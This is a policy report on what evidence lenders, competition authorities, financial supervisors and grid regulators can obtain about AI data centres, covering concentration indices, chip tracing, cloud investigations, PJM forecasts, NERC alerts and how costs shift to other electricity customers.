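A lender deciding whether to finance a particular data centre can get much more direct evidence about it. Clifford Chance describes banks that help to draft the contracts they will lend against, and lawyers who check them clause by clause. One reason for this scrutiny is that a take-or-pay contract can be weaker than it looks, because the customer may be able to deduct penalties for poor service. Some lenders also receive live reports on the computing service's performance, and can stop lending or demand early repayment if performance deteriorates. A financial supervisor relying on quarterly accounts would learn of the problem much later.

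Clifford Chance earns fees from such deals, so it may be describing the careful ones. It also notes that lenders in Western Europe increasingly finance land with a power connection before any customer has signed, so there is no customer contract to read.

A supervisor can look across many lenders. Suppose five banks each lend $3 billion to a different landlord, and all five landlords have the same AI developer as their tenant. Each bank sees a $3 billion loan to a separate borrower, but a supervisor that collects all five loan files can see that $15 billion depends on one company. As securities regulators, SEC staff can ask a company for the unredacted version of a contract it has filed. But they do so to judge whether investors have been told enough, and a central bank has no automatic right to see what the company provides.

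Bank supervisors have no direct view of some lenders. On the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The three banks are arranging the loans with first claim on the chips, and Broadcom has promised to support the chips' value up to the amount of those loans. Blackstone, an investment firm, is the only provider of the committed loans with second claim, which would take losses first. The announcement names the lenders but does not disclose the rent, the interest rate or the covenants. Bank supervisors can ask the three banks for their files, but because Blackstone is not a bank, supervisors would need another way to see the riskier debt.

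## Concentration: who controls chips, clouds and access

The vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips for Anthropic will own a large amount of computing capacity but use none of it. An official measuring concentration has to decide whether to attribute that capacity to the vehicle, Broadcom or Anthropic. The answer depends on what counts as control and on which product's supply the official is measuring.

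Competition authorities often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's market share in per cent:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800. The authorities also consider how much a merger would raise the index. The increase is twice the product of the two firms' shares.

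### One industry, several indices

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate counts chips in H100-equivalents, the usual unit, which weights each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly 25% and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. Figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply about 11% for Meta and 3% for xAI.

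That leaves 35% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Suppose they hold 17%, 12% and 6%. The index is then

25² + 17² + 12² + 11² + 6² + 3² = 1,224

plus a small amount for the other owners, who hold 26% between them. An even split among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would lower it by only about 60, so the assumption matters little. The unnamed owners matter more. If they are hundreds of small firms, they add almost nothing, but a single firm holding the whole 26% would add 676 and push the index above 1,800.

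Other definitions of the market give very different results.

| Market | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| AI chips, by designer | Nvidia over 50%, Google about 20% | At least 2,900 |
| AI chips, by owner | Google 25% | About 1,220 |
| UK cloud infrastructure, by revenue | Amazon and Microsoft 30–40% each, Google 5–10% | About 1,800 to 3,300 |
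| Models that businesses reach through an API | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% | At least 2,050 |

The UK row uses the ranges that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published in 2025. The bottom row uses figures from *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026). An API is the connection through which outside developers send requests to a model.

OpenAI owns very little hardware, yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, probably more than any other AI developer. Google DeepMind came next with 1.58 million, about a third of what Google owned. Anthropic had 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory just under a million and xAI 615,000. If those five are the whole market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is about 2,220. If the market is all the AI computing in operation, which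 Epoch AI puts at around 16 million H100-equivalents, the same five firms contribute only about 325 points to the index.

Competition authorities usually define a market by asking what customers could switch to if the price rose by 5 or 10%. A hospital running a small model could probably rent from dozens of firms. A developer that needs 200,000 connected chips at one site has far fewer options, so a concentration index covering every chip in the world would badly understate its suppliers' power.

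### What outsiders can trace

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but found the facilities for only 15% of them. Figures like this often reach policymakers, and this one needs two corrections.

The 20.2 million figure is in H100-equivalents. One of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and an older chip may count as less than one, so the number of physical chips could be quite different.

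The 15% is also out of date. It appears to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered by then. Those sites would make up only 12% of 20.2 million. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported 44% coverage across 86 sites. The *Methodology* for that database puts coverage at 46% of deployed capacity on 3 December, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Outsiders can therefore locate perhaps three times the share that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, although the interval is very wide.

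The ownership figure is better supported. The five hyperscalers' 71% and xAI's 3% add up to 74%, fairly close to the 78% that 15.7 million H100-equivalents represents. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the remaining H100-equivalents to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave are probably the most important of these other owners, alongside government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories.

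Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership describes a statistical estimate that starts from the total number of chips sold; nobody followed individual chips to their buyers. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half, and analysts estimate each company's part. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, which is about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI assigns Microsoft a similar share of the chips after allowing for the discounts that the largest cloud companies get.

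Epoch AI checks the results against what the companies spend. The analysts' figures put Meta at 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At 11% in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen during a year of rapid AI investment, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%. It then runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the middle result and a range.

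This is a reasonable way to estimate the largest owners' shares, but some inputs are based on little data. Oracle's share for 2024 rests on one research firm's estimate, and the split of AMD's chips relies mainly on estimates from that year. Epoch AI also defines ownership informally. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, and it may count chips partly owned by outside investors as a technology company's.

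Finding the buildings takes different evidence. The satellite photographs that Epoch AI used to date construction at Abilene can also reveal how many chips a site could hold, because the computers' heat has to go somewhere. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and converts this into power for the computers. It then divides by the power each chip needs:

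number of chips = computer power / (power per chip × overhead)

In one common Nvidia system, the overhead for processors, memory and networking brings total power to about 1.74 times what the AI chips draw. At that ratio, a site with 100 megawatts for computers and chips that draw one kilowatt each would hold around 57,000 chips. Epoch AI finds that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, but it has also made larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and greatly overestimated a single building's power at 1.5 gigawatts.

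The method works badly for small sites and those without visible cooling, such as those built to Amazon's standard design. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

Even a complete map of AI data centres would not show who controls the computing inside them. Epoch AI ranks DayOne Nusajaya, in Malaysia, as the fifth-largest known AI data centre by computer power, but lists no owner or user for it in its June 2026 table. For CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, it lists the owner but no user. Cloud companies and their tenants have the contracts that would supply the missing names.

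### Why a large share does not prove exclusion

Competition authorities worry about foreclosure in AI, where a firm that controls an input uses it to hold back rivals that depend on it. For example, a company that sells access to its model and also runs its own coding assistant could give rival assistants slower responses. A large market share alone doesn't establish foreclosure, since a firm may have gained it with a better product and may treat its competitors fairly.

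Whether a model company profits from slowing a rival's app depends on more than market share. Suppose the slowdown drives away 100 of the rival's customers, and 30 of them move to the model company's own app. If the company earns $20 on each new customer, it gains $600. If it also loses the $4 in fees that the rival paid it for each of the 100, it loses $400, so the slowdown is profitable. A company with the same market share that earned only $5 on each new customer would gain $150 and lose the same $400, so it would lose money overall.

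Besanson turns this trade-off into a formal model in which the company gives its own app better service if

αm·s₁(1 − s₁ + s₂) > pρη / q

The left side is the gain from winning customers. Here α is how much an app's quality depends on the AI model's service, m is the profit margin on the company's own app, s₁ is that app's market share and s₂ is each rival's share. The right side is the lost revenue from rivals, where p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival enters the market, η is how strongly entry responds to service quality, and q is the quality the rivals get. This economic model assumes a single supplier and identical rivals. A rival's best protection is switching to another company's AI model, but the economic model includes this only through η, which doesn't separate switching from closing down.

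The model is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for ranking companies. Besanson calculates a quality gap of 0.27 for Google, the highest of the four companies studied, on a scale where service quality runs from 0 to 1. But the paper's own inputs (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and 20 rivals) cannot produce a gap that large. The gap is the left side minus the right, and with these inputs the left side cannot exceed 0.084, whatever Google's market share.

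Besanson also proposes that regulators impose duties on a company only after measuring discrimination, among other conditions. Besanson lists Google and OpenAI as meeting every condition but acknowledges that no public data systematically measure the gap. The conclusion about the two companies therefore relies on the model rather than on the measurement that the proposed test requires.

The paper's most valuable part is a table that matches each quantity in the model to something a regulator could measure. The version below also lists who would hold the evidence.

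| Quantity | What a regulator could measure | Who holds the evidence | Basis of the value in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the model's service | Survey of app developers | App developers | Judgement |
| Reach of the company's own products | Number of products, weighted by users | The company; partly public | Inferred |
| Cost of switching supplier | Contract length, technical dependence | The company and its business customers | Judgement |
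| Quality gap | Speed, errors and limits in own and rival apps | The company's logs; testers can measure part of it | Calculated from the model |
| Gap between open and restricted models | Scores on the same tests | The company and customers with access | Estimated from partial test data |
| Share of customers shut out of the best model | List of those with access | The company | Observed |
| Profit on the company's own app | Accounts for that product | The company | Inferred |
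| Response of rivals to worse terms | Number of active developers before and after a change | The company | Judgement |

An authority could begin measuring the quality gap without asking the company for anything. Besanson suggests sending identical requests through the company's app and the API, at the same time of day, for several months. The comparison would be imperfect because the app may add instructions, search tools or stored answers. Usage logs would help distinguish the effects of these features from deliberate slowing.

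Logs would also help with a dispute that Besanson describes. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, some developers thought the previous version had got worse and suspected the company of moving computing capacity to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A shortage of capacity, a change in what users were asking for, and real discrimination could all have looked the same to outsiders.

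Exclusion from a whole model is easier to see. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, to about 12 partner organisations, which by Besanson's estimate shut out 95% of paying customers. API market shares would not reveal this restriction. Nor does the restriction prove that Anthropic was trying to harm competitors, since it gave a safety reason and its partners included Google and Microsoft. By June it had launched a model of the same class for general use, so a regulator that took a year to investigate would have finished after the restriction had largely ended.

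### What competition authorities obtained by demand

Competition authorities can get much of this evidence by using legal powers to require firms to hand over records or answer questions. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which it could do without accusing them of breaking the law. The FTC asked for the agreements behind the cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, the reasons for them, the investors' rights over decisions, and the companies' own analyses of competition.

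A year later, FTC staff reported that the cloud companies had gained shares of their partners' revenue and, in some cases, consultation or exclusivity rights. The agreements also required the developers to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for the developers to switch providers and give the investors sensitive information about them.

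The law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so its public report describes the kinds of contract terms but omits many details. In 2024, however, FTC staff were able to read the kind of terms that Anthropic redacted from its prospectus exhibits two years later. The study did not result in an order to change the agreements, which would require a separate case. Bloomberg had already reported in November 2024 that the FTC was opening a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses.

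The CMA's investigation went further into cloud companies' finances. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, asked the CMA in October 2023 to investigate the cloud market. The CMA could require companies to supply documents and data, and it examined costs, profits, customer contracts and internal papers. In its final decision, in July 2025, it found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power and that customers rarely switched. It attributed this to technical barriers, the fees for moving data out of a cloud, and the terms on which Microsoft licensed its software for use on rival clouds.

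The contracts also helped the CMA conclude that discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending were not harming competition. It had been concerned that these discounts might shut out smaller cloud providers. An authority relying on market shares and complaints could easily have concluded the opposite.

The published decision is hundreds of pages long, but many figures are removed or replaced by ranges. Readers can't tell from the ranges whether the index for UK cloud infrastructure is barely above 1,800 or well over 3,000, although the CMA had the exact revenues. The decision imposed no remedies but recommended that the CMA prioritise, early in 2026, an investigation into whether Amazon and Microsoft should have "strategic market status", a legal label that lets the CMA set rules for a particular firm. Such an investigation can take nine months, so the July 2025 decision could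 not have led to binding rules by that route until late 2026 at the earliest.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened three cloud investigations under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places duties on large digital "gatekeepers". Two concern whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. The law normally identifies gatekeepers partly by how many users they have, which works poorly for a service whose customers are businesses. Neither cloud service met the usual thresholds, but the Commission can demand internal information to decide whether they are important gateways anyway.

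The third investigation covers the whole market, including obstacles to connecting different clouds, access to customers' data, the bundling of services, and unbalanced contracts. The Commission announced the subjects of all three investigations but must keep the firms' business secrets confidential. It aimed to finish the investigations of Amazon and Microsoft in about twelve months, by November 2026, and to report on the wider market within eighteen months. A company designated a gatekeeper then has six months to comply, so even on that timetable the main duties would not apply until 2027.

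### Suppliers that banks depend on

Financial regulators measure concentration by how much of the financial system would stop working if a supplier failed. A cloud company with 3% of the market's revenue might seem unimportant to a competition authority, but if it ran the payment systems of a country's five largest banks, a single failure could cause a national emergency.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing and data services. The register must include which important functions depend on each supplier and how easily the firm could replace it. The three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets, combine these registers, so they can see how many firms depend on the same supplier.

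In November 2025 the authorities named 19 critical suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They published the list but not the registers. An overseer can now demand information from each supplier and inspect its premises. If a supplier refuses, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. But the overseer can only recommend changes to how the supplier runs its service. If the supplier ignores serious risks, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it.

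The UK has a similar scheme, but the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the financial regulators' advice. The regulators' rules, which took effect in January 2025, require only designated suppliers to report serious incidents, test their systems and assess their own weaknesses. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, and called for it to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

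Both schemes exist to keep financial services running, so supervisors have little reason to collect evidence on whether a cloud company charges AI developers too much or favours its own models. The registers also cover only the financial sector's own suppliers and the subcontractors behind important services. A bank's register might show that it uses an AI model running on Oracle's cloud, but it would not show that OpenAI relies on Oracle to train its next model.

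## Grid burden: electricity demand and who pays for it

Data centres burden an electricity system in four ways: they use energy over the year, add to peak demand, change their demand quickly, and can raise other customers' bills. Published estimates usually give annual energy use, but most decisions about a particular line, power station or electricity rate depend on the other three.

### Why an annual total is not enough

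A data centre's annual electricity use does not show its peak demand or how fast its demand changes. Suppose one data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts all year, while another draws 200 megawatts for half the hours and nothing for the rest. Each uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, but the second needs a line with twice the capacity. If its demand also rises from zero to 200 megawatts in seconds instead of an hour, the grid operator needs equipment that can respond just as fast.

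| Quantity | Unit | Decision that needs it | Who has the best record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual energy | Megawatt-hours | Planning fuel supply, setting emissions targets | Utility, on-site plant operator |
| Peak demand | Megawatts | Sizing lines, securing enough power stations | Developer before opening, utility afterwards |
| Speed of change | Megawatts per minute | Holding reserves, setting protective equipment | Data-centre operator |
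| Cost to other customers | Dollars | Setting electricity rates | Utility, grid operator |

Even the annual total for the United States is an estimate. The Berkeley laboratory's 2026 figure uses commercial data from three companies that sell market research (Omdia Research, S&P Global and the International Data Corporation), as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. National totals will probably continue to be based on commercial data until operators' own figures become available through sources such as the US government's statistical survey.

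A national total also leaves out large regional differences. *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that data centres used 4.7% of electricity nationally in 2024, but that hyperscale sites alone take at least 10% of the electricity sold in at least four states.

A data centre can make the grid harder to run even when its demand is steady. PJM, which operates the grid for 67 million people in and around the mid-Atlantic states, has this problem in spring and autumn. Demand normally falls in those seasons, which gives the owners of power stations and lines time for maintenance. But data centres keep drawing nearly the same power, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026), so it is harder to take equipment out of service.

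### Who knows about a planned data centre

A developer knows whether it has a customer, which other sites it is considering and when the chips are due. The utility sees the connection request and, after the site opens, its metered electricity use. PJM sees its region's combined demand, but it learns about individual plans mostly from utilities.

PJM has no queue of its own for large loads, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). It relies on electricity suppliers to propose additions to its long-term forecast. In September 2026, 12 utilities presented proposals, mainly for data centres, and PJM began reviewing them under new guidelines meant to better account for how likely each project is to go ahead. A utility's view of that likelihood may still depend heavily on what the developer chooses to tell it.

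In July 2026, PJM's board decided to create a registry of large loads. Under PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), the companies that run local networks must supply the information. PJM would give relevant records to the bodies that need them and publish only what confidentiality rules allow. A state regulator could therefore see much more of an entry than the public.

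Residents may see none of this evidence. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before revealing who will use a site or how much power it will need. They have ordinary commercial reasons, since landowners would raise their prices if they knew a hyperscaler was buying, and competitors could learn where it planned to expand. But if the agreement lasts until the council votes, residents can't ask about the power line or their bills while the council can still refuse permission.

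The secrecy can continue after a site opens. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from obtaining figures on how much water Google's data centres used. The city released the figures after a settlement the following year. Aldern notes that data-centre operators are also reluctant to disclose the electricity use of individual sites.

A council could answer many of the residents' questions by publishing a data centre's maximum electricity demand, the cost of new grid equipment and the share of that cost other customers would pay. It wouldn't have to name the company or release its contract. But in a county with only one data centre, even an anonymous demand figure would reveal something about the company's business.

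### One project, several forecasts

A developer that wants one data centre may ask several utilities for a connection to see which can supply power first, and later withdraw all but one request. If the utilities don't know about each other's requests, they will count the same project several times.

Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of building one 500-megawatt data centre and asks four utilities for a connection. The expected demand is 0.8 × 500 = 400 megawatts. If each utility gives its own request an 80% chance, their forecasts add up to 1,600 megawatts. In general, when a developer files n requests for a project of size L that has probability P of going ahead, the combined forecast is

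n × P × L

when it should be P × L.

The utilities could correct the total by assuming that each request has a 20% chance of being built. They might get this discount about right from past experience, but it would become unreliable if developers started filing more requests for each project. The discount also wouldn't show which of the four utilities needed to build anything. A regional registry could match the requests if it recorded the company behind each one, since a developer may apply through subsidiaries with different names. A registry for PJM would still miss a duplicate request filed in Texas.

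PJM's capacity auctions show how much can depend on such forecasts. In these auctions, power stations commit to being available in a later year. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the price reached its cap and the shortfall in reserves grew. The auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short for the year beginning in June 2028, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). PJM proposed to buy the missing capacity separately under contracts of up to 15 years.

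Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large loads. In November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts, a reduction of about 91% (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Duplicate requests are only one possible reason for the lower forecasts. Utilities also revise forecasts when developers delay or abandon projects.

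A modest correction to the demand forecast can greatly reduce the projected shortfall, because the shortfall is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose a region is forecast to need 170,000 megawatts and has 163,200. Lowering the forecast by 6,170 megawatts, less than 4%, cuts the shortfall from 6,800 megawatts to 630.

PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Fact Sheet* listed a maximum average price of $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, 6,831 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion a year and 630 megawatts about $128 million. PJM first planned to start buying in September 2026, but it now aims to start on 1 March 2027 and will recalculate the shortfall first, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). The delay could save customers a lot of money if the lower forecasts are right. If they are too low, PJM may be short of power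 on the days of highest demand.

### When 1,500 megawatts disappears

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in under 90 seconds. Data centres have batteries and backup generators to protect their computers from such dips. At some sites, the equipment counts disturbances and, after three within a minute, switches the site to backup power until staff reconnect it to the grid. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid almost at once.

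Supply and demand on a grid must match at all times. When demand drops suddenly, voltage and frequency rise, and too large a rise can make power stations disconnect as well. Operators in Virginia had to bring the voltage back down. The incident would barely show in an annual total. If all 1,500 megawatts had stayed off for an hour, the lost consumption would have been less than 0.001% of what American data centres use in a year.

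Similar disconnections have occurred elsewhere in the eastern grid and in Texas (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). Planning studies did not predict these losses, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2026), which writes reliability standards for the grid. Planners can simulate a voltage dip, but they need to know how each data centre's equipment will respond.

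In September 2025 NERC issued a lower-level alert about large loads. The responses showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and similar sites. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, for only the third time in its history. In *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), it asked planners to collect detailed information about each site.

| Information about the data centre | What a planner can do with it |
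|---|---|
| Lowest and highest expected demand in each season | Check whether lines and power stations are large enough |
| Fastest expected rise and fall in demand | Plan reserves that can respond in time |
| Settings of backup and protective equipment | Simulate which voltage dips would disconnect the site |
| Shares of power for computers and for cooling | Model how each part responds to a disturbance |
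| Plans for on-site generation | Estimate when demand will leave or return to the grid |
| Use for training, inference or other work | Anticipate different patterns of demand |

NERC did not demand these records for itself. It required grid planners, transmission owners and grid operators to answer whichever of its 33 questions applied to their roles by 3 August. It asked whether they already followed seven recommended actions, when they would start if not, and how much work this would take. An operator could answer every question that applied to it without disclosing anything about a particular data centre. NERC would then combine the American answers into an anonymised report for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale markets.

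NERC did not send the alert to data-centre companies because they were not on its register of organisations that must follow its rules. The seven actions were also voluntary, so NERC could not penalise a grid company for ignoring them. NERC could therefore learn which grid companies were unprepared, but it could not make a data centre hand over its settings.

Transmission owners have more influence over new sites, because they can require the information as a condition of connection. NERC recommended that they do so, and that they install recorders to capture what happens at a site during a disturbance. Operators of sites that are already connected have less reason to cooperate unless their contracts require it. Planners also need to know when a site changes use. NERC gives the example of a cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training centre, which could make the original information misleading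 even if maximum demand stayed the same.

NERC has proposed registering data centres directly. The draft rules would cover sites with at least 20 megawatts of demand, a connection at 60 kilovolts or more and over 1 megawatt of computing equipment. NERC planned to write binding standards by the end of 2026, and they could take effect in 2027 if FERC approves them, as E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports.

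### How other customers end up paying

A data centre can raise other customers' bills even if it pays for every unit of electricity it uses. Suppose a region's existing customers need 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $200 per megawatt per day. New data centres need another 5,000 megawatts, and the extra demand raises the price for everyone to $250. The data centres pay $1.25 million a day, but existing customers pay $5 million a day more than before, or about $1.8 billion a year.

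An unneeded power line also shifts costs, because if the data centre closes early or never opens, the utility still recovers the line's cost from its remaining customers over decades. To calculate either cost, a regulator needs the price of the new equipment, a forecast with and without the data centre, and the rule for dividing costs among customers. The data centre's meter readings don't provide this information.

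Responsibility for these costs is split between FERC and state regulators, which set the rates that households and most businesses pay. In June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their terms for large loads or propose new ones within 60 days. FERC also gave them 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation. The proposed reforms covered five subjects:

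- faster and more efficient studies of connection requests;
- protection against cost shifting, including clearer information on transmission costs;
- sites that share a location with a power station;
- new services for customers that can reduce their demand;
- joint studies of large loads and the power stations that serve them.

FERC ordered PJM to explain why its existing terms should not be found unjust and unreasonable for doing too little to limit cost shifting or show who pays for network upgrades (Akin Gump, *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development*, 2026). In November, PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power stations in a single year-long review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). The same planners could then compare new demand with the supply meant to serve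 it.

The orders apply to costs that move between transmission customers, such as one utility and another. FERC left it to the states to prevent costs from moving between retail customers, such as a data centre and a household. PJM's board likewise said in July that PJM had no authority to allocate retail costs to individual data centres. State regulators can set a data centre's retail rates but may lack PJM's regional data. The board promised to give states information from the planned registry and from PJM's billing systems.

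A complete registry would help PJM identify new large loads without enough new generation of their own, but it would not give PJM more authority over them. PJM had proposed that these loads reduce their demand before other customers during shortages. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because the curtailment rules intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

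PJM's plan to buy more capacity has raised the same question of who pays. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents household customers, opposed the original version. In *OPC asks federal regulators to reject PJM ‘backstop’ procurement of generation*, it argued that ordinary customers could end up paying for power stations that PJM was buying because of projected data-centre demand. The amended plan changes how PJM would divide the costs and what financial guarantees suppliers must provide, but states still decide how those costs are passed on to individual customers.

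The US Department of Energy filed its position on the plan in October 2026. It wanted large users to pay for the generation and equipment they need, and it called for "accurate and transparent demand information" (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). The filing also recommended continuously tracking whether developers open, delay, shrink or cancel each project. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that this would help assign the cost of new power stations to the customers responsible.

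Suppose PJM buys 1,500 megawatts because three developers each plan a 500-megawatt data centre, and one cancels after the contracts are signed. Unlike the initial forecast, a tracking record could show who should pay for the spare 500 megawatts, if the rules allow someone to charge the developer that cancelled. The body that sets the charge would need to see the record, but the public would not need to know why the developer cancelled.

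### How a deposit reveals a developer's plans

Utilities can learn something about a project's chances without reading the developer's contracts. A tariff sets the prices and terms on which a utility serves a class of customers. Martucci (2026) reports in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that large-load tariffs have multiplied since early 2025 and increasingly include upfront payments, exit fees and schedules for how quickly demand will grow.

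A deposit makes it expensive to reserve power for a project that will probably not happen. Suppose the developer gets the deposit back if it builds and loses it otherwise. Let p be the developer's own estimate of the chance that it will build at this site, V the value of an early place in the queue if it does, and D the deposit. Applying makes financial sense if

pV > (1 − p)D

which is the same as p > D / (V + D).

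If V is $40 million and the deposit is $10 million, the developer will apply whenever it sees more than a 20% chance of building. A developer choosing among four equally likely sites has a 25% chance of building at each, so it will apply for all four. If the deposit is $60 million, it will apply only when the chance is above 60%. It must then narrow its choice to one site before applying, so it no longer files duplicate requests.

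The developer reveals its confidence by paying or declining to pay, without having to publish its other possible locations or show the utility its customer's contract. In the earlier grid upgrade example, approval made sense if the load had at least a 60% chance of arriving. If the regulator knew that V was $40 million and trusted the developer's judgement, a $60 million payment would be enough to justify approval.

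In practice the regulator has to guess V, which will vary between developers. A hyperscaler that valued an early connection at $400 million would pay the same $60 million deposit for a site with only about a 13% chance of going ahead. A smaller developer with a much more certain project might be unable to raise the money. Developers can also be too optimistic about their own plans, and a deposit does not correct this.

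A deposit protects other customers even when it reveals little. If the utility has spent $100 million on a line and keeps a $60 million deposit when the developer leaves, others have at most $40 million left to pay. An exit fee gives similar protection after the site has opened. It also discourages a developer that expects to leave early from signing a long contract.

Ramp schedules discourage oversized connection requests. Suppose a contract requires a data centre to pay for at least 80% of the capacity it reserves. If it reserves 500 megawatts but uses only 250, it must still pay for 400. A developer that expects to use 250 therefore has a reason to request a smaller connection or a slower increase. Planners then get a more realistic forecast for each year, although they still won't know why the developer expects that demand.

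These tariffs work only if utilities enforce them. Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that public opposition to data centres, changing state policies and the way utilities make their profits are complicating efforts to weed out speculative projects. Many utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so a doubtful project can still appeal to them if other customers will cover the cost of failure. A state regulator that lets a utility waive deposits would therefore need to check the utility's forecast as carefully as the developer's.

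## Data-centre registers that governments keep confidential

A state regulator who doubts a utility's forecast for a new data centre could compare it with the power existing sites use. If similar sites typically draw half the power they asked for, the new one may do the same. That comparison requires figures from individual sites. The European Union began collecting them in 2024, and the United States proposed a national survey in November 2026. Both plan to publish little more than totals. European officials may use one site's figures for planning if they keep them secret, whereas American officials could use one company's answers only to compile statistics.

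### What European operators report

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make data-centre operators publish specified facts about each site, except those protected by trade-secrecy law. It also provides for a European database that the public can see only in aggregate. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets the detailed rules, which apply to any site whose computers and network equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. That threshold is low by AI standards, as the site in Abilene has more than 1,600 times that capacity.

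Operators first had to report by 15 September 2024 and must now report by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. They give the site's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date. They also report its floor area, the installed power demand of its computers, and how much energy the whole site used, how much the computers used and how much came from backup generators. Other indicators cover water, waste heat and renewable energy.

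An official can calculate a rough measure of utilisation from two of these entries:

average load = computers' annual energy / (8,760 hours × installed power demand)

For example, a site with 10,000 kilowatts installed whose computers used 43.8 million kilowatt-hours in a year ran at 50% of capacity on average. Idle chips also draw power, so this figure would overstate how much of the equipment was working.

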